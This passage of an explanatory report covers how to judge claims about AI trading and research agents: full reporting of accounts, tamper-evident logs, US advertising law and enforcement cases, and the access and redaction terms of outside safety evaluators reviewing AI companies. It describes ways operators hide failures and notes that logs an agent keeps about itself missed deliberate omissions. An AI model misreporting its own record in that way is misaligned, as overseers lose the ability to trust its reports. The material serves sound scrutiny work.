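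The standards leave two gaps that matter for agents. Including accounts that pay no fee is optional, so an operator could test ten agents with his own money and leave out the failures. A composite also includes an account only for complete measurement periods, usually months. If an agent loses most of its money in ten days and the owner closes the account the next day, that loss may never enter the composite. An agent's record should therefore include every account, whoever owns the money, up to the day the account closes.

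### Two sets of rules for trading agents

Xu and colleagues turned their review of trading studies into a protocol that matches each decision with the records a reader needs to check it:

| Decision | What the researcher does | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fixes the assets, capital, period, benchmark and main score before the final test | Dated plan, departures, failed runs |
| Assets | Reconstructs the list for each date, or fixes one before the test period | Selection rule and its date, treatment of companies that disappeared |
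| Information | Lets the agent use only what was available at the time | Timestamps of inputs, memories and trades |
| Model memory | Records every model version and training cutoff | Which model traded in which period |
| Settings | Separates development from the final test | All configurations she tried, with dates |
| Costs | Deducts trading, borrowing and computing costs | Costs of each trade, results under other assumptions |
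| Uncertainty | Repeats complete runs and tests different market conditions | Results of every run, stopping rule |

They recommend calculating costs in two steps. The researcher first subtracts costs from the profit on a fixed list of trades to see how much of the original profit remains. She then reruns the agent with those costs included, because having less cash or trading later can change its decisions.

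The protocol is stricter than the criteria in their review, but they have not tested how much following it would change reported returns.

Barton and colleagues learned their rules the hard way. They list 17, and say that a retraction or failed claim lies behind each of them. Four concern how to read a trading log:

- Treat each day as one observation, because trades on the same day depend on the same market. Their margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow when they treated every position as independent. By that measure, 6,400 positions carry only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.
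- Define a group before looking at its results, or report every definition. They tried 35 overlapping definitions of one group, and a single positive result among so many could easily be chance.
- Include open positions. An agent that closes ten trades with a profit of $100 each while holding two that are down $800 each can report a gain of $1,000, but it has lost $600.
- Check which days each group traded. A group can look skilled because its agents were active mainly when the market rose. This check took less than an hour to overturn the two claims about profitable groups that the team retracted.

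The team also labels its findings by strength of evidence. A "firm" finding comes from a registered analysis of the whole period, uses days as the unit for calculating uncertainty, and has passed at least one other check. A "provisional" finding is narrower or depends on a questionable choice. The team lists its retracted findings with the reasons, including an apparent trading advantage that turned out to be a timestamp error.

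These labels help readers quickly see which results to rely on. But the team assigns them to its own work, so a "firm" label doesn't replace an outside check.

### Short reports for trading and research agents

A short report can fit in a table. Both examples are invented.

| | Trading agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Beats equal holdings of the same 30 stocks, after costs | Finds training methods that improve results on new data |
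| Fixed in advance | One configuration, 30 stocks, 12 months | One configuration, 50 projects, one confirmation test per finding |
| Everything started | Six accounts of $50,000 each, one closed in August | 50 projects with 1,900 experiments, 8 projects unfinished |
| Main result | +3%, compared with +7% for equal holdings | 5 confirmed improvements, or 10% of projects (95% interval 4% to 21%) |
| Other results | Accounts ranged from −24% (closed) to +18% | 7 other claimed improvements failed the confirmation test |
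| Costs | $4,200 for trading and $1,800 in model fees, already deducted | $6,000 for computing, plus 40 hours of staff time |
| Human help | None | Staff repaired access to data in three projects |
| Earlier trials | 40 configurations, on older data | 15 prompts, on other projects |
| Correction for trials | None, one configuration | Bonferroni, for 12 confirmation tests |
| Departures from the plan | New model version from June, after the provider withdrew the old one | None |

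The five trading accounts that stayed open gained 8.4% on average, so leaving out the closed one would have made the agent appear to beat the benchmark when it had trailed it. But the full result doesn't show that the agent is worse than the benchmark, because a four-point gap in one year could easily be luck.

Only five of the research agent's 12 apparent discoveries passed the confirmation test, so each confirmed discovery cost $1,200 in computing, excluding staff time. The operator could have advertised all 12 at $500 each.

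### Logs can be incomplete or staged

An operator can leave runs out of a log or enter false ones. Including a hash of the previous entry in each new one makes later edits visible, but it can't reveal a run that nobody entered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log that the agent's own software kept about itself exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

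In practice, the best approach is to keep the log outside the agent's software and compare it with records the operator doesn't control. For example, if the log shows 12 million tokens but the model provider billed the account for 30 million, the operator needs to explain the difference. Logged trades can be compared with the exchange's own records.

None of this catches an operator who runs extra tests through another account. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

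Dated plans have a similar weakness. An operator could write ten plans, publish only their hashes, and later reveal the plan that worked. A public register that lists every plan under the operator's name would expose the other nine, but an operator who used ten names could still hide them.

### Exploration before the plan

Developers learn what to test by trying things, and they can't pre-register an idea before they have it. Vaccaro also quotes an argument by Horton and colleagues that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need pre-registration more, because researchers can easily run hundreds and report one.

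The developer can explore freely, label those results as exploratory, and then commit to one configuration and test it on new tasks. The plan can allow for some changes. One of Vaccaro's examples is a rule to give the agent more context if it scores below 20% in the pilot.

Outsiders usually can't verify how many prompts the developer tried, and she may not remember. A final test on new tasks makes the exact number less important, but for a slow trading strategy, new data may take years to arrive.

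### Trade secrets

A company may reasonably refuse to publish its prompts or current positions, but it can disclose the number, dates, results and costs of its runs without revealing how the agent works. If it also publishes a hash of the prompt, it can later prove that it didn't change the prompt. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its log and lets the operator reveal individual entries to an outsider.

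Hopewell and colleagues recommend that researchers make medical data "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". Barton and colleagues did something similar when they published totals and averages for their second fleet but withheld the raw logs, which identify users.

Withholding data still limits what readers can check. Daily returns are enough to calculate a Sharpe ratio, but they don't show whether the agent had access to news published after it traded. Publishing every trade would help readers check this, but it might also let competitors copy the strategy. Delaying publication reduces that risk more for fast strategies than for slow ones.

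### Agents that change before the test ends

A test that takes years will outlast most models. If the claim is about one version, the developer can freeze that version, though the result will describe an old product. If the claim is about a service that she keeps updating, the record should cover every version and give the date of each change.

Suppose a trading service loses 6% and 4% in its first two quarters, switches to a new model, and then gains 9% and 2%. A record that starts with the new model shows a gain of 11%, while the full year shows a gain of 0.3%. The report should give both figures, because the new model may be better, but the developer shouldn't be able to drop earlier losses from the record by replacing the model.

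Freezing an agent isn't always possible, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends recording the date of access and archiving all inputs and outputs. These records may reveal a change but can't undo it. For slow trading strategies, researchers still can't gather strong evidence about a model before it is replaced.

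## Check the report against the law and outside evidence

Sellers must follow advertising law, even though good reporting practice is mostly voluntary. In the United States, several sets of rules already limit what a seller can say about an agent's results. Which rules apply depends on what the seller offers and who is buying.

### Rules for investment advisers

The strictest rules cover investment advisers that must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the SEC's marketing rule, an adviser can't include or leave out results, or choose time periods, in a way that isn't fair and balanced. The adviser must show returns over one, five and ten years, or over the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter, except for private funds. An adviser that shows a return before fees must also show the return after fees beside it.

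An adviser that advertises one account must generally include every other account with a similar strategy, unless leaving some out makes no material difference. The rule also covers accounts that hold the adviser's own money, which firms may omit under the voluntary investment performance standards. So an adviser that secretly ran ten accounts with similar strategies generally couldn't advertise only the best one.

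The SEC's rule treats backtests as hypothetical performance. An adviser may show them only if it has policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience and explains the assumptions behind them and their risks. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that advisers generally couldn't meet these conditions in an advertisement to the general public. But the rule doesn't explicitly require advisers to disclose how many configurations they tried, so an adviser could explain its assumptions at length to a suitable client without mentioning the other 99 it had tested.

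An adviser might also advertise the performance of only part of an account, which the SEC calls extracted performance. Suppose an agent splits an account equally among five stocks, which return +60%, −10%, −20%, −25% and −25%. The account has lost 4%, but the adviser wants to advertise the 60%. In January 2023, SEC staff said that an adviser doing this would also have to show that stock's return after fees, according to Ontra's *New FAQs significantly impact SEC Marketing Rule compliance*.

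The staff have since withdrawn that answer. Under the current guidance, SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), the adviser can show the 60% before fees without an after-fee figure, as long as it labels the 60% clearly. It must also show the whole account's returns, before and after fees, at least as prominently and over a period that includes the same dates. A reader would then see the 4% loss. If the adviser instead picks winning trades from several accounts, the result may count as hypothetical performance.

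The guidance similarly lets an adviser advertise a Sharpe ratio calculated before fees if it gives the whole account's returns before and after fees. If an agent's returns have a standard deviation of 10%, fees of 3% a year cut a ratio of 0.8 to 0.5, so a reader should check whether an advertised ratio is before or after fees.

A fixed fee of $30 a month takes 0.07% a year from a $500,000 account but 7.2% from a $5,000 one, so customers with small accounts can do much worse than the advertised account. In 2020, the SEC said that an adviser must use the higher fee in its advertised returns if new customers will pay more than the advertised account did. In January 2026, SEC staff said that whether an adviser must do this depends on the circumstances, and that advisers can explain the difference in other ways. The staff's guidance has no legal force, so whether an advertisement is misleading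 still depends on the rule itself.

European Union rules are stricter than US rules about short records. EU investment firms must base past performance on complete 12-month periods, and they can't make it the most prominent feature of an advertisement. An agent that has traded for seven months has no complete period to report, but a US adviser could advertise its full seven-month record.

### What the SEC has punished

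According to the compliance company Smart RIA, one of the first cases under the marketing rule involved hypothetical performance. In 2023, the SEC charged Titan Global Capital Management with advertising annualized returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a year. A three-week gain of about 21% would produce that figure, because compounding it 17.4 times over a year multiplies the money by roughly 28.

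Most of the SEC's AI cases concern whether the AI existed. The SEC (2024) announced that two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. The charges included violations of the marketing rule, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for “AI Washing”* (2024). Later that year, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital over the firm's false claims that it used AI to trade for clients.

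In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases when contract workers were making them by hand. An agent's record can hide human help in the same way, on a smaller scale.

These cases are easier to bring than a case about selection. Investigators can ask a company to show them its AI, but an adviser with a real agent and a real profit may have kept no record of the trials it left out. The marketing rule requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for their factual claims and to be able to support them if the SEC asks, but members of the public have no right to see the evidence.

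### Trading bots and business software

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices futures markets and commodity fraud, including many cryptocurrency schemes. In 2024, it warned the public about bots advertised with returns of tens of thousands of percent or "100 percent 'win' rates". In one of its cases, customers lost nearly 30,000 bitcoins, then worth about $1.7 billion.

Even a genuine 100% win rate is poor evidence that a bot is profitable. Suppose a bot gains 1% on 95% of its trades and loses 25% on the others. It loses an average of 0.3% per trade, but it has a 36% chance of winning its first 20 trades in a row. A seller with three such bots would probably have at least one perfect record to advertise.

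The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers most other advertising, including for coding and business agents. Advertisers need evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. It also sued Ascend Ecom, which promised customers income from online stores run with AI, alleging that those customers lost at least $25 million. In August 2025, it sued Air AI, a seller of AI sales agents, over its earnings claims and refund promises.

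Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In a 2025 case, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the tool only on academic writing, and that the tool was right 53% of the time on general text. An agent's track record can mislead customers in the same way if the agent was tested on only one kind of code or in one rising market.

The FTC's endorsement guides address selection more directly. If an advertisement features a customer with unusually good results, the advertiser generally has to disclose what most customers can expect, and a "results not typical" disclaimer is rarely enough. An advertiser that features one of the winners from the first DX fleet should therefore disclose that the median account lost about half its money.

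### Agents inside a brokerage account

Different rules apply depending on how a brokerage offers an agent to the public. If the firm's own agent recommends or makes trades for a fee, the firm is probably acting as an adviser, so the marketing rule applies. If customers connect another company's agent, the brokerage might advertise only that the connection is easy and safe. It then needs no performance evidence because it makes no claim about profits, but customers may still assume that a large brokerage wouldn't offer an agent that loses money.

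The brokerage could also let customers backtest their own instructions to the agent. The marketing rule exempts many interactive tools from its conditions on hypothetical performance if the firm explains how they work and warns that the results are hypothetical. But customers can still mislead themselves by testing many sets of instructions and picking the best. If a customer tries 20 useless sets on one year of prices, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average, by luck alone.

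Before turning on such an agent, a customer should look for the after-fee returns of all accounts that used it, compared with a suitable index. The number of customers, the amount traded and the agent's speed are not substitutes for this comparison.

### Claims that no performance rule covers

Most agent claims fall outside the SEC's detailed rules, and some fall outside advertising law altogether.

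| Claim | Main US rules | Set format for results? |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser advertises its agent's returns | SEC marketing rule | Yes |
| A company sells a cryptocurrency futures bot | CFTC rules and fraud law | Partly, for some registered firms |
| A company advertises that its agent fixes 90% of bugs | FTC law | No |
| A start-up tells investors that its agent needs no human help | Securities fraud law | No |
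| A researcher publishes a benchmark score | Usually none, unless it helps sell something | No |
| A hobbyist with nothing to sell posts a profit | Usually none | No |

Someone who sells the same trading signals to everyone may also fall outside the marketing rule, because US law exempts publishers of genuine, impersonal investment advice. Fraud law still applies to them. When a seller is outside the rules, the reader can't assume that anybody required the missing numbers, though this doesn't make the seller's claims less likely to be true.

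### What a blockchain can prove

Many cryptocurrency agents trade on public blockchains, where anyone can look up an account's transactions. These records are better evidence than a screenshot, because the operator can't delete a loss or change the date of a trade. Alpha Arena's trades were public too, and anyone could see which agents lost because Nof1 had named the competing accounts.

A blockchain doesn't list all the accounts that one person controls. Suppose an operator puts $10,000 in each of two accounts and borrows to triple the size of each bet. The operator uses one account to bet that bitcoin will rise and the other to bet that it will fall. If the price rises by 20%, the first account gains about 60% and the second loses about 60%. The operator has lost little except fees, and can now show the public a real account with a large profit.

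Analysts can sometimes find the second account by tracing where the money came from, but the trail may end at an exchange that pools its customers' funds. The trades also don't prove that an AI model chose them. A person could have placed them by hand, or stepped in whenever the agent was about to make a mistake.

The operator can partly fix this by publicly naming the account before its first trade. The operator then can't choose the account for its past profit, unless they name many accounts in different places and later mention only one. A system that requires every agent to trade through one public contract works better, because anyone can count all the accounts, including the empty ones.

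### Evaluators who can publish bad results

A favourable outside test is weaker evidence if the reader would not have heard about a failure. Suppose half of the agents on sale are good, and a test gives a favourable report to 80% of the good ones and 20% of the others. If the tester always publishes, an agent with a favourable report has an 80% chance of being good. If sellers can order four independent tests and release only the best result, 99.8% of the good agents and 59% of the others will have a favourable report, and the chance that an agent with one is good falls to 63%.

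The best-documented agreements of this kind are between AI companies and the groups that assess their safety. These groups don't check trading profits, but a buyer could ask the same questions about an outside test of any agent.

METR's earlier terms relied on Anthropic's restraint. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR's published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

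METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and could publish its overall report without their approval. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Such withdrawals could create survivorship bias among the companies assessed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and says its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions.

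Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for a METR team and said METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it also decides what falls within them.

These redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know the published evidence is incomplete but can't fully check the conclusions.

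OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Two of the assessors have described their terms in detail. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

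| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Six weeks, a handful of models | Six people for four months, limited scope |
| Redactions | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Intellectual property and other private information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
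| Other limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | No results on models that only OpenAI uses | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can prove it separately |
| Can disclose that limits affected the conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for Transluce's report. If a problem appears only in an unreleased model, the public won't learn about it from Transluce. The full findings still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. Transluce has editorial control, takes no payment from OpenAI, and will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

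Limited access can make an evaluator less likely to find a bad result, even if it is free to publish one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat and that some can speak only to approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at another group, Nightingale, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

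Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This right is especially valuable because a finding of no problems means little if the assessors weren't allowed to look where problems were likely.

Evaluators also need to test the system that customers will buy. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. An advertisement for an agent may name an evaluator that tested only the model.

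### A check that takes ten minutes

A reader with only the public claim can do the following in order, stopping as soon as the claim fails a check that matters to them:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the agent's version, the dates and the result. If the advertisement doesn't give enough information to do this, there is nothing to check.
2. Find out whether the result came from real use or a simulation. For a backtest, compare the test dates with the model's training cutoff.
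3. Look for the total number of accounts, runs or problems, and for earlier versions that the seller tried. Search for the seller's older announcements, which may mention agents that have since disappeared.
4. Look up what a simple alternative did over the same dates, such as holding the same shares or using the previous agent.
5. Subtract the fees that you would pay on your own account, or the cost of failed attempts and of the time spent checking the work.
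6. Test the result against luck. For a trading record, multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years. The answer should be at least 2 for a single trial, 2.8 for the best of ten and 3.5 for the best of 100.
7. If the seller wants to manage your money, look up the firm in the SEC's adviser database, or in BrokerCheck for a brokerage. A listing doesn't vouch for the results, but a missing one is a good reason to stop.
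8. Find out who else tested the agent, who paid them, and whether they could have published a failure.

Suppose an advertisement says that an agent made 40% in three months by trading technology shares. A search shows that the same shares rose by 15%, so the agent was 25 points ahead. If an unskilled agent's return typically differs from the market's by 20 points over three months, the best of ten such agents would be about 31 points ahead. A seller could therefore expect to beat the advertised result by opening ten accounts with unskilled agents and showing only the best one.
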